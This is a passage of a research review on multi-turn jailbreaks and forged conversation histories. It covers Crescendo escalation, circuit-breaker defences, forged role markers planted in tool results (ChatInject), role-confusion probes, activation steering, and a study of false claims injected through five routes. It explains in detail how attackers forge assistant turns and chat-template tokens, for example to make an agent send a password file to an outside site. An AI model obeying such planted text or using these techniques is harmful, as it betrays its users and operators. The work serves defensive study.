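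*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent figures. On HarmBench, Crescendo succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Claude Opus 4.6 with one attempt and 40.9% with ten. On GPT-5-mini, the rates were 3.1% and 18.2%. The paper describes these as transfer attacks, which replay existing prompts without adapting them to the new model's replies. Because that adaptation is Crescendo's main advantage, the figures probably understate what a full version could do.

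The effect of ten attempts is also smaller than the single-attempt rates would suggest. If every request to Claude Opus 4.6 had the same 10.7% chance on each independent attempt, ten attempts would succeed on

1 − (1 − 0.107)^10 ≈ 68%

of requests, well above the observed 40.9%. Some requests must be much easier than others, and more attempts of the same kind add little on the hard ones.

### What escalation costs and what it leaves behind

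In an escalation attack, the attacker has to get every reply from the model, which takes time and money. Song and colleagues calculated that generating one Crescendo attack took an average of 11 calls to language models and about 26,500 tokens, including calls to write prompts and judge answers. The Context Compliance Attack needs only one request to the target.

The attacker also has less control over what the replies contain. An attacker who forges a reply can write exactly what they want, but a real model may add a warning, drift to another subject or refuse. Each refusal gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

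In return, the escalation attacker gets replies that the model actually wrote. They are in the model's own style, so a model that has learned to spot inserted text has none to find, and they pass a history integrity check. The attack works on a website that keeps the conversation on its own server and accepts only the next message from the visitor.

Backing up, which removes a failed exchange from the history, is a partial exception. Novikova and colleagues point out that their attack can do this only because the caller supplies the message list. Every turn in the resulting history did take place, but the refusals are missing. This mild form of history tampering deletes real turns instead of adding false ones, and a server that kept the full record could detect it. A chat service with an edit button openly lets users do the same thing.

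An attacker who can't delete messages can still continue after a refusal or start a new chat. In Novikova and colleagues' test, leaving failed exchanges in place reduced the success rate from 51.1% to 35.6%. The Context Compliance Attack, by contrast, depends on access to the message list.

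## Does it matter who wrote the earlier turns?

An attacker can copy a whole escalation attack, including the replies, and submit it as history. If the attacker edits the message list and copies every word, the model can't tell the copy from the original. The effect is less clear when the copied replies lose their assistant label or were written by another author. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) looked for an answer in the model's internal activity. Two of them had helped devise Crescendo.

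### A defence that Crescendo got past

Their starting point was a defence called circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the model can still write the harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers target the answer itself. The researchers trained a copy of a model on two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. For a harmful text x, they compared the original model's internal activity h(x) with the copy's activity h′(x), and trained the copy to minimise

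max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))).

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The training therefore pushes the copy away from the activity that the original model used to write harmful text. For ordinary text, the training minimises the distance between h(x) and h′(x), so that the copy keeps its normal abilities. A copy that begins a harmful answer may then start producing gibberish. Zou and colleagues also removed the user's request from harmful examples, so the defence should depend less on how the user asked.

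On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, circuit breakers lowered the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine attacks and one plain request. The success rate of prefilling, an attack that writes the start of the model's reply, fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations. Even in that setting, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) improved one of the nine attacks and raised its success rate to 100%. That attack adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so it requires control of the model, which a visitor to a website wouldn't have.

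Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo against the same hardened model. They tried each of ten harmful requests 20 times, with up to ten turns and ten backtracks per run. Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the model without circuit breakers.

Comparing 54.2% with 3.8% exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the two studies used different requests and judges. The change within each study is a better guide. Circuit breakers eliminated about 90% of the successes in Zou and colleagues' tests but only about 16% of Crescendo's. The effect also varied by request, with success falling from 55.6% to 7.1% for one weapon-related request and rising from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. Most of these percentages are impossible with exactly 20 runs, so the counts must exclude some runs. The researchers also found that the automated judges' verdicts didn't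 always match their definition of success.

Results for Cygnet, a stronger model that Zou and colleagues built by combining circuit breakers with other controls, support the same conclusion. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded only 0.8% of the time on average, but *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people attacking it over several turns succeeded 70.4% of the time.

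### The same reply with more or less history

To find out why Crescendo worked on the hardened model, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks on it by hand. They then trained probes on the internal activity of both versions of the model, using 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn answers from the two datasets used to train the circuit breakers. The probe classifies each token of an answer as harmful or harmless from the 4,096 numbers the model produces for that token.

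On data held back from training, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one. These scores may be too high because the researchers appear to have split the data by token instead of by answer, so tokens from the same answer could be in both the training and the test data.

They then applied the probes to the final, harmful reply of each Crescendo conversation. They kept this reply the same and varied how many of the latest turns the model read with it. In the earlier notation, for a conversation of n turns, the input was

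x_k = (q_(n−k+1), r_(n−k+1), …, q_n, r_n).

The model reads only the last question and its reply, r_n, when k = 1, and the whole conversation when k = n. In each case, the probe measures the share of tokens in r_n that look harmful.

As the researchers added turns, this share tended to fall in both models, usually most sharply between one turn and two. Only a conversation about firearms lacked that sharp first drop, and it may have been unlike anything in the harmful training examples. With the full conversation in context, the model's activity during the final reply was closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones, even though the reply's wording was the same.

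Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each question in a Crescendo attack contains little that is openly harmful, so the model's activity stays in its harmless range throughout. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs to give the harmful answer but still represents that answer as harmless. This would explain why circuit breakers often fail against Crescendo but stop prefilling, in which the attacker writes openly harmful words into the model's own reply. On this account, how harmful the text looks matters more than who wrote it.

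The probes can't establish this by themselves, because they were trained only to tell two collections of text apart. The harmless collection included ordinary instructional conversations, so the probes may have responded partly to how much a text resembled a lesson. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may measure something other than harmfulness. A useful control would have put unrelated, harmless turns before the same final reply. If those turns had lowered the harmful share just as much, the effect would have come from the length or format of the conversation.

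### Four versions of one conversation

The comparison that matters most for history injection varied how the model received the earlier text, and the final reply was again the same.

| Version | What comes before the final reply | Share of the reply that looks harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Every turn, with its proper label | Low |
| Single prompt | The same text as one user message | Nearly the same |
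| Masked replies | Every turn, but the final reply can't draw on the earlier replies | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
| Bare request | A direct request for the harmful content | Clearly higher in every conversation |

Removing the assistant labels made almost no difference to the model's activity and little difference to its behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the hardened model each conversation as a single user message and let it write the last reply itself, it produced the harmful answer in four of the five cases and refused in the firearms case.

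They don't consider this a practical attack, because the attacker would have to supply the model's replies. But a forger does supply them, and could take them from a model with weaker safeguards. Cheng and colleagues had already pasted Mixtral's answers into one message to Llama-2, and this worked about as well as the real conversation. They measured only the attack's success, so their test supports only the behavioural half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' result, on a different model.

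The masking results are less clear. In a conversation about an illegal drug, hiding the earlier replies made the final one look more harmful, so the model's own words had apparently helped to make it look harmless. Masking had a much smaller effect in other conversations, where most of the influence seems to have come from the user's questions. But a small effect doesn't prove that the replies were unimportant, because the mask may have only stopped the final reply from drawing on them directly. If so, the later questions could still have carried some of the replies' content, since the model had processed those questions with the replies visible.

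These results all come from five conversations and two versions of one small model from 2024. The researchers also chose conversations that had already succeeded, so changing the format could not have improved the results much. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The near-identical activity is stronger evidence than the success count, but it concerns how the model represents a reply and doesn't directly measure whether the model would write it.

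### When the label does matter

Other studies found that labels matter a lot. Kaya and colleagues' instruction to write a program worked far more often as an assistant message than as a user message. When Wei and colleagues blanked out the markers between typed turns, the forged replies became much less effective on most models.

The difference may come from what the earlier text contributes. Kaya and colleagues' forged message was an order, and the force of an order depends on who gives it. Wei and colleagues' forged replies showed the assistant agreeing with certain opinions, and that agreement gives the model little information if it came from someone else. The replies in a Crescendo conversation mostly supply information and a draft to build on, which are just as useful whoever wrote them. If this is right, the success of a forged offer like the one in the Context Compliance Attack should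 depend more on its label than the success of a forged Crescendo conversation does. No one seems to have tested the two side by side.

The single-prompt test also changed the label on the model's replies but not their wording. The replies still sounded like the model, so it could have continued to treat them as its own. Ye and colleagues showed how much this resemblance can matter by testing forged reasoning, a passage in a user's message that imitates the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. They tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Standard jailbreaks and plain requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on three of the models and between 17% and 52% on the three versions of GPT-5.

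The forged reasoning worked 60% of the time when its justification was absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt, and 63% of the time when it was plausible. But when another model reworded the passages to remove the target's characteristic style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models evidently responded to text that sounded like their own thinking, even though it was labelled as coming from the user.

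So apparent authorship can influence a model even when the label doesn't. Cheng and colleagues' borrowed answers are the best evidence that this influence is weak in an escalation attack, since Mixtral's replies presumably didn't sound exactly like Llama-2's. Forged reasoning is different because a model uses its reasoning to decide whether to comply, and normally has no cause to check it.

### One message or several

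In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) kept the user's words the same and varied only the number of messages. They disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution code and sent each request either in one message or split across several. They labelled the results of 382 tests by hand, across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

On average, the whole version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided version 24.1%. The differences between models were larger. Of the requests that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one form, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only when whole. On GPT-3.5, every request that worked when divided also worked whole, but a third of those that worked whole failed when divided.

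Part of the reason is that some models couldn't follow the code. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the whole requests and 16.7% of the divided ones. Among requests that models understood, the success rate rose to 28.7% for whole requests and 36.1% for divided ones. *TurnWise* (2026) compares answers to ordinary tasks in single-turn and multi-turn form, and it also treats the ability to handle a conversation as separate from the ability to do the task. A multi-turn attack may therefore fail only because the model lost track of the conversation.

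Chance could also produce much of the difference between the two forms, because Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once in each form. Suppose a prompt succeeds half the time in either form. If each form is tested once, the prompt will succeed in at least one form 75% of the time and in exactly one 50% of the time. Two-thirds of the successful prompts would then appear to depend on the form, even though the form had no effect. The lopsided result for Claude 3 Opus is harder to explain by chance, but its percentages would fit a total of just 12 successful prompts, with five succeeding only in one form and one only in the other. Chance alone would split six prompts at least that unevenly about 22% of the time.

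Splitting a coded message across turns is also quite unlike Crescendo, an escalation attack that builds on the model's helpful replies. The first pieces mean nothing by themselves, so the model cannot reply helpfully. In one example, Claude 3 Opus responded to the first piece by apologising and pointing out that the list of substitutions was missing. The experiment therefore measures the effect of extra turns without helpful replies.

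Ha and colleagues instead took 537 successful jailbreak conversations written by people, dropped the model's replies, and combined the user's messages into one prompt in three different layouts. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and a score of 0.25 or more counted as a success.

| Model | Original conversation | One prompt, average of three layouts | One prompt, best of three layouts |
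|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 86.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% |

The single prompt leads by up to 17.5 percentage points in the last column, which the paper emphasises, but that column gives the single prompt three chances and the conversation only one. When each layout is compared separately, the single prompt usually did better on GPT-4o and Mistral-7B and worse on Llama-3-70B, and made little difference on GPT-4o mini. It also tended to produce less harmful answers on some models. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the original conversations received the maximum score, compared with 16% to 23% of the single prompts.

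The original conversations were also at a disadvantage, because the attackers had adapted each message to their target model's replies, and a different model may reply differently.

Ha and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who found that putting all the questions into one prompt without any replies cut success on Llama-2 by more than half. One possible explanation is that Ha and colleagues' prompts still led the model to answer the earlier questions before the last one, so it wrote its own supporting text within a single reply. The studies also used different models and requests, and neither tested this explanation.

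### Comparisons that change more than the turns

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) found a much larger advantage for multi-turn attacks. Its benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. In the five categories of harm where single-turn attacks worked least well, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

The single-turn and multi-turn attacks had the same harmful aims but different text, because a different attack generator wrote the single-turn prompts. Song and colleagues had also built the benchmark by keeping conversations that worked on several models, which favours the multi-turn attacks. Choosing the categories with the lowest single-turn scores also makes a large gain more likely, because some of those scores will have been low by chance.

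The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. On one small DeepSeek model, the benchmark succeeded 83.3% of the time according to Llama Guard and 26.6% according to GPT-4o mini. Human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard much more often on that model, but they also found that it marked 60% of the harmless answers as harmful. We therefore can't tell from the 44.8% how much the turns themselves contributed, and the figure doesn't contradict the small average difference that Gibbs and colleagues found.

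Extra tries can also produce a large gap. *AutoAdv* (2025) reported 86% success over five turns against 35% in one. If each turn were an independent try with a 35% chance, five turns would succeed about 88% of the time. Real tries aren't independent, but the calculation shows that escalation may not have contributed to the 86%.

*SoK*, a 2026 review of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (not the catalogue of prompt injections with the same short title), compared a direct request, repeated requests with small changes in wording, and the Foot-In-The-Door escalation attack. The repeated-request and escalation conversations were similar in length. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama-3.3-70B, so repetition helped slightly, but much less than escalation did.

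This is good evidence that the content of the earlier turns matters more than their number. It may overstate the gap, because the repeated requests left refusals in the conversation, and Novikova and colleagues found that leaving failed exchanges in place made their attack less successful.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the number of turns the same and changed the order of the preliminary questions. On Llama-3, questions that became steadily more harmful succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 48% for a random order and 46% for mild questions throughout. On Vicuna-7b, the escalating questions and the mild ones both succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 24% for a random order. Gradual escalation was never worse than the alternatives on the seven models tested, but it wasn't necessary on some weaker models. An attacker who forges the history can also choose this order and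 write replies that fit it.

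## Forged conversations inside web pages and tool results

So far, the person forging the history has mostly been the person talking to the model. But an agent, a model that uses tools such as web search or email to carry out a task, also reads text written by other people. Anyone who can write a web page, review or email that the agent will read can hide instructions in it, which is called indirect prompt injection. They can also hide a whole made-up conversation in it.

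Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot to summarise the reviews of a jacket, and one review was written by someone who sells hats. The review ends with a few lines of fake conversation in which the customer asks for a hat as well and the chatbot agrees to put one in the basket. If the model mistakes these lines for part of its conversation with the customer, it may add the hat.

### One chance to speak

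The hat seller can't use Crescendo, because it requires the attacker to read the model's latest reply before choosing each message. A reviewer writes only once, in advance, without knowing what the customer will ask or what the system message contains, and never sees the model's answer.

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, got around this by putting forged user messages and model replies in tool results, with role markers that imitate the chat template. The attack reaches the model the same way as any indirect injection, uses forged turns as history injection does, and at least outwardly resembles an escalation attack.

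To separate the effects of the dialogue and the forged markers, Chang and colleagues put either a bare instruction or a dialogue into the tool result, each with and without the markers. GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn dialogue for every instruction. Each dialogue gives a believable reason for the request, breaks it into harmless-looking steps, and ends with the assistant promising to carry it out along with the user's original task.

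They used two public benchmarks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, each with a simulated tool result, and checks whether the agent then calls the tools that the attacker wants. AgentDojo runs whole tasks over several steps and checks whether the attacker's goal was reached. Chang and colleagues used 389 of its cases, set in a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. These are the average success rates on six models with published templates (Qwen-3, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok-2):

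| Content of the tool result | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Instruction with forged markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Dialogue in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Dialogue with forged markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

Adding forged markers to a bare instruction raised its success rate on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. The markers made an even bigger difference to the dialogue on InjecAgent, where the unmarked dialogue succeeded less often than the unmarked instruction, but the marked dialogue had the highest success rate.

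With markers in place, the dialogue succeeded more often than the bare instruction by only about seven percentage points, and it did worse in four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Persuasion may explain little of this lead, because the two attacks also framed their requests differently. The bare instruction opened by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, the approach that worked worst in Kaya and colleagues' tests, while the dialogue presented its request as an addition to the user's task.

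The number of turns hardly affected success either. If the dialogue worked as Crescendo does, by moving towards the request in small steps, more turns ought to help, at least up to a point. The assistant's closing promise makes the dialogue look more like the forged agreement that Wei and colleagues typed into user messages. Removing only the promise would test this, but Chang and colleagues don't report doing so.

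A different advantage of the dialogue may be that the victim is less likely to notice the attack. On GLM-4.5, the dialogue succeeded in 48% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 20% for the marked instruction, yet the agent completed 68% of user tasks under both attacks. This didn't hold for Qwen-3, which completed 81% of user tasks without an attack and only about 28% under either attack.

### Borrowing another model's format

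The markers in these tests came from the target model's own template. An attacker may not know which model an agent uses, and the templates of many commercial models are secret, so Chang and colleagues also tested each model with other models' templates.

On InjecAgent, injections written in another model's format often succeeded less often than plain-text ones. GLM-4.5 followed 57% of the injections in its own format and at most 0.3% in any other. Llama 4 followed half of the plain-text injections, but between 14% and 41% of those in other models' formats. Kimi K2 was an exception, following 54% of the injections in Qwen-3's format, which shares a turn-ending marker with its own. On AgentDojo, injections in another model's format succeeded more often than plain text in most pairings, though usually less often than those in the target model's own format.

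The attack also transferred to some models with secret templates. On AgentDojo, using the format of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6% to 40%. Chang and colleagues suggest that closed models use formats close to those of their open relatives. That similarity can't fully explain the transfer, because the best format against xAI's Grok-3 on InjecAgent came from Google's Gemma 3 and raised success from 2% to 51%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, no borrowed format exceeded 10.3% on AgentDojo, compared with 8.2% for plain text. Chang and colleagues claim strong transferability in their abstract, but the attack transferred much better between some of these pairs than others.

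Similar attacks have followed. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) describes one that plants a forged assistant reply and a forged user request. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that forged user turns in tool results still worked on GPT-5 and, in some cases, on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Measuring which role a model perceives

The application correctly labels the hat seller's review as tool output. Ye and colleagues argue that models still obey such text because they infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, and give it the authority of the role it resembles. They call this role confusion.

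Measuring it was tricky because tags and style go together in real conversations. User text carries user tags and also reads like questions and requests, so a classifier trained on conversations could learn either. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. Because the words stayed the same, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity could learn only how the tags changed that activity.

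The resulting role probe gives each token t a probability for each role. For the user role, Ye and colleagues call it Userness:

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t),

where h_t is the model's activity at that token, usually taken from a middle layer. They then applied the probes to conversations, which the probes had never seen in training.

On 200 real conversations and four open models, user messages wrapped in tool tags scored between 76% and 88% for Userness and no more than 20% for being tool output. With the correct tags, their Userness had been between 84% and almost 100%. If tags determined how the models perceived text, Userness would have fallen to near 0% with the tool tags. The probe was trained only to distinguish tags but responded strongly to style, which suggests that the models represent tags and style in much the same way.

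Forged reasoning showed the same pattern. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages scored an average of 79% as the model's own reasoning, compared with 68% for its genuine reasoning. The rewording that cut the attack's success from 61% to 10% also lowered the forged passages' score to 29%.

### One thousand attempts on an agent

Commands from users don't have one recognisable style, so Ye and colleagues needed another way to vary Userness in an ordinary indirect injection. They kept the command fixed and changed the text around it, using 212 framings. Some stated that the command came from the user, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some didn't indicate any role. The command told an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to send a file of passwords to an outside website, although the user had asked only for a summary of a web page.

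Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

Perhaps such framings are just better attacks, and Userness only goes along with them. To check, Ye and colleagues fitted a model of the probability p that an attempt succeeds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01·U + 0.84·(framed as user) − 0.64·(framed as tool).

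U is the command's average Userness, from 0 to 1. Each bracket is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise, and a command framed as assistant text is the baseline. For two attempts with the same declared role, a difference of 0.1 in U multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, which would turn a 20% chance into a 31% chance. The probe therefore provides information beyond the declared role.

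### Markers matter too

Ye and colleagues say that tags provide no reliable boundary inside the model. ChatInject's results suggest that tags still matter, since GLM-4.5 obeyed forged turns in its own format and ignored almost all the others.

Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of the marker tokens separately from the effect of their text. In a genuine chat template, each marker is a single reserved token that appeared in the model's training data at the boundaries between messages. The same characters can also be encoded as several ordinary tokens. The researchers forged turns in tool results and encoded the markers both ways, so that only the tokens differed. They also padded the reserved version elsewhere to match the token count of the ordinary version, to rule out an effect of length.

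Without the reserved tokens, the attack success rate fell by 39 to 66 percentage points on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. For one type of attack on Llama 3.1, it fell from 98% to 40%, below the 52% for the same injection with role names written as plain words. On Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by at most eight points. But when the researchers stopped that model from reasoning before it acted, the drop on the same attack grew to 50 points, so the model had apparently been inferring from the text that a new turn had begun.

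These results limit the claim about style more than they contradict it. Ye and colleagues tested whether the true label around a passage overrides its style, and found that it usually didn't. Zhan and colleagues tested a false marker inside the passage, which, like style, is a cue the attacker supplies. Both cues can influence a model, and their relative weight differs between models. In the three pairs of models that Zhan and colleagues compared, the version trained to follow instructions favoured reserved markers more than the version without that training, so this training seems to strengthen the cue that a forger copies.

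### What role confusion predicts for forged assistant turns

If the role confusion explanation is right, a forged reply that sounds like the model should pass for the model's own words wherever it appears. Probe readings support this, since assistant text inside tool tags still scored between 85% and 98% as assistant text. The wrong tags affected its score even less than they affected user text's.

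However, Ye and colleagues had each model write those replies afresh, so the style really was the model's own. A hat seller's imitation might score lower. They also didn't test whether these scores predict how well a forged reply works as an attack. Their attack experiments covered forged reasoning and commands made to look like the user's.

Other studies give the prediction mixed support. Wei and colleagues' typed replies lost most of their effect on most models without markers between the turns, although the wording was the same. A short line of agreement may have too little style to identify its speaker, so the model may rely more on the marker. In the tests of prefill awareness, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised inserted text much more easily when another model had reworded it, but was hardly any better at resisting it. Under role confusion, words that sound less like the model's own should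 also influence it less. However, those insertions carried a genuine assistant label, which may have been enough by itself to give them influence.

The evidence on forged system messages conflicts. On gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that position mattered more than tags for the system role. Text near the start of the input registered as system text whatever its label, while a properly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5%. This suggests that a system label should add little to a message forged in the middle of a conversation. Yet in Kaya and colleagues' controlled tests, where the forged message came after the shop's own instructions, the system label was the most effective one across the five OpenAI models combined. Ye and colleagues tested the position effect on only one model and warn that training on system messages varies widely, so the effect may not hold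 for the models behind those chatbots.

### Why it doesn't explain Crescendo

An escalation attack involves no role confusion, so even a role probe that classified every turn correctly would not detect it. Ye and colleagues accept this limit because their definition of prompt injection excludes such attacks.

They speculate that confusion builds up over long inputs, which would help explain many-shot jailbreaking. In their measurements, forged reasoning looked increasingly like the model's own as the passage went on. But a many-shot prompt also consists of forged turns, so even if the idea is correct, it wouldn't extend to Crescendo, where the model writes its own turns.

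Forged conversations and multi-turn jailbreaks both benefit from a model's tendency to build on its own words, but in a multi-turn jailbreak such as Crescendo, the model actually wrote those words. A model that always knew who had said what could therefore resist the hat seller's forged conversation and still be jailbroken by Crescendo.

### Does the perceived role cause the behaviour?

When Ye and colleagues changed the text, both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because they controlled the wording. But a new framing or style alters many things at once, so the perceived role could be a by-product of whatever makes the model comply. A more direct test keeps the text fixed and edits the model's internal activity.

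In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) shifted the model's activations on tool results along chosen directions. On gpt-oss-20b, shifting them along the direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, a shift of matching strength along that direction had no effect, but a different direction, found by comparing injections the model had followed with injections it had resisted, did work.

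The probe readings showed the same split between models. Successful attacks on gpt-oss-20b had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers examined, but on Qwen3-30B Userness didn't predict success. Ye and colleagues had found that style outweighs tags in a model from the same Qwen3-30B family. Apparently, a model can represent planted text as the user's even if that doesn't determine whether it obeys the text.

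Even on gpt-oss-20b, the planted instruction looked more like tool output than the genuine record beside it did in 96% of samples. So attacks that look more like user text succeed more often on that model, but they don't have to look more like user text than their surroundings do. Russinovich also found a direction that separated attacks cleanly, but editing it left the success rate at about 30%, which shows that a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause.

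Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, examined where in the network such information takes effect. Their probe distinguished a command that the user wants carried out from the same command in a note that the user wants summarised. It worked well on Qwen-2.5-7B even when quotation marks were misleading. They separately calculated a role direction, the difference between the model's average activity for commands it should carry out and for commands it should treat as data. They then took pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied the part of the activity along this direction from one to the other. Copying it in layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, although the role was already readable before the later layers. Copying it in layers 18 to 22 changed the choice in 82% to 98% of pairs.

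Both prompts in each pair were genuine requests that needed different tools, so this shows that the direction can affect a decision, but not that a change of role does. A separate experiment by Yu and colleagues gives more direct evidence that role matters. Reducing the activity along the role direction late in the network cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. Together, the edits support the view that perceived authority has a causal effect in gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-2.5-7B, but the Qwen3-30B result counts against it as a general explanation.

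Some injections may not need the model to mistake anyone's role. Russinovich studied attacks that keep the agent's intended action but change one detail, as if the hat seller got the chatbot to send the jacket to a different address. Probes on the planted text predicted whether such an attack would succeed barely better than chance. They could detect success only when the model was writing the false detail into its action. By then the model had typically quoted the planted sentence in its own reasoning and adopted it, so it was acting on words it had written itself.

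## One false statement delivered in five ways

An attacker who forges a conversation may want the model to accept a false statement rather than carry out an action. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (September 2026), Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues tested how much the delivery method matters by presenting each false claim to the model in five ways. Only one method put the claim in a forged reply, and it worked worst. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies in which forged agreement worked so well.

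### Ten claims and five routes

The models were GPT-5.4 Mini from OpenAI, Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite from Google and GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu. The ten claims came from mathematics, physics, history, chemistry and geography. Nearly everyone knows that some of them are false, such as the claims that 1 + 1 = 1 and that Kyoto is the capital of Japan. Others are harder to judge, such as the claim that the longest straight line over water is 12,400 km, when it is about 32,000 km.

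Each session had 15 turns, counting a user message and its reply as one turn. In the first four, the user asked ordinary questions about the topic and the model answered truthfully. The false claim arrived by one of these routes at turn 5:

- **Own reply:** the researchers replaced the model's fourth reply with a false one, and the user's next message referred to it.
- **Argument:** the user described a faulty chain of reasoning and said that the model had produced it earlier.
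- **Cited paper:** the user said that a new peer-reviewed paper had overturned the fact.
- **Retrieved source:** the prompt contained a block made to look like a database result, quoting a journal.
- **Instruction:** the prompt contained a block made to look like a system override, which told the model to treat the claim as true for the rest of the session.

In the last four routes, the researchers replaced the fourth reply with a short statement of the true fact, so the history itself contained nothing false. Turns 6 to 15 were fixed follow-up questions.

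Each model went through 500 sessions, with ten runs of every claim on every route. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged each reply. A reply counted as adopting the claim if it affirmed the claim or built on it, but not if it discussed the claim as an explicit hypothesis. The adoption rate is the share of turns, from turn 5 onwards, in which the model adopted the claim. Each figure below covers 1,100 turns.

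| Route | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reply | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Argument | 0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Cited paper | 0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Retrieved source | 0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| Instruction | 0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted a claim. Gemini's 0.1% comes from a single turn about Kyoto. With the instruction, Gemini and GLM each adopted the claim at least once in all 100 sessions, often inventing axioms, treaties or physical principles to justify it.

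A human reviewer checked 120 of the labels and changed 16 severity scores but none of the yes-or-no adoption labels. This agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate because the reviewer could see an automated label for each turn and knew which model had written it.

Acceptance also varied widely between claims, which the averages don't show. Gemini accepted the cited paper at least once for four of the ten claims and never for the other six. The ten runs of each claim used the same text at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, so they were nearly repeats of one another. When Giovanny and colleagues reran two of the claims with more randomness, Gemini never accepted the cited paper, although it had done so in 83% of turns for the claim about Kyoto. Ten claims are a small sample, and the 23.5% in particular looks unreliable.

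Averaging over turns also mixes how often a model accepts a claim with how long it keeps it. GLM adopted 1 + 1 = 1 from the retrieved source in nine of 110 turns. It would get the same score by accepting the claim at turn 5 in nine of the ten sessions and dropping it immediately afterwards. In the rerun, which has one observation per session, GLM accepted the retrieved source every time. Its 15.8% may therefore reflect quick recovery as much as resistance. This problem doesn't affect the own-reply result on Gemini, since one turn can't come from more than one session.

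### What counted as recovery

Giovanny and colleagues counted a session as recovered if the model rejected the claim in at least one later turn. GLM recovered in 172 of its 182 affected sessions (94.5%) and Gemini in 195 of 264 (73.9%). Gemini did not recover in the other 26.1%, and under the instruction its share of unrecovered sessions rose to 40%, compared with 6% for GLM.

A session counts as recovered even if it later returns to the false claim, which happened in more than 80% of recovered sessions on each model. Under the instruction, GLM recovered in 94 of 100 sessions but still adopted the claim in 84.2% of turns.

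The follow-up questions probably caused some of this wavering. Several treated the session's "established" facts as settled, which favours the false claim. Another told the model what a standard textbook says and asked it to reconcile that with the session's facts. A model that went along with each question would appear to recover and relapse. The instruction also covered the rest of the session, so a model that "recovered" was disobeying its user.

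### Why did the forged reply fail?

The most obvious explanation is that the models knew the answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the supplied text when they are less sure. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the less plausible a passage was, the more models kept to what they already knew. A forged offer of a discount code, by contrast, doesn't contradict anything in the model's memory.

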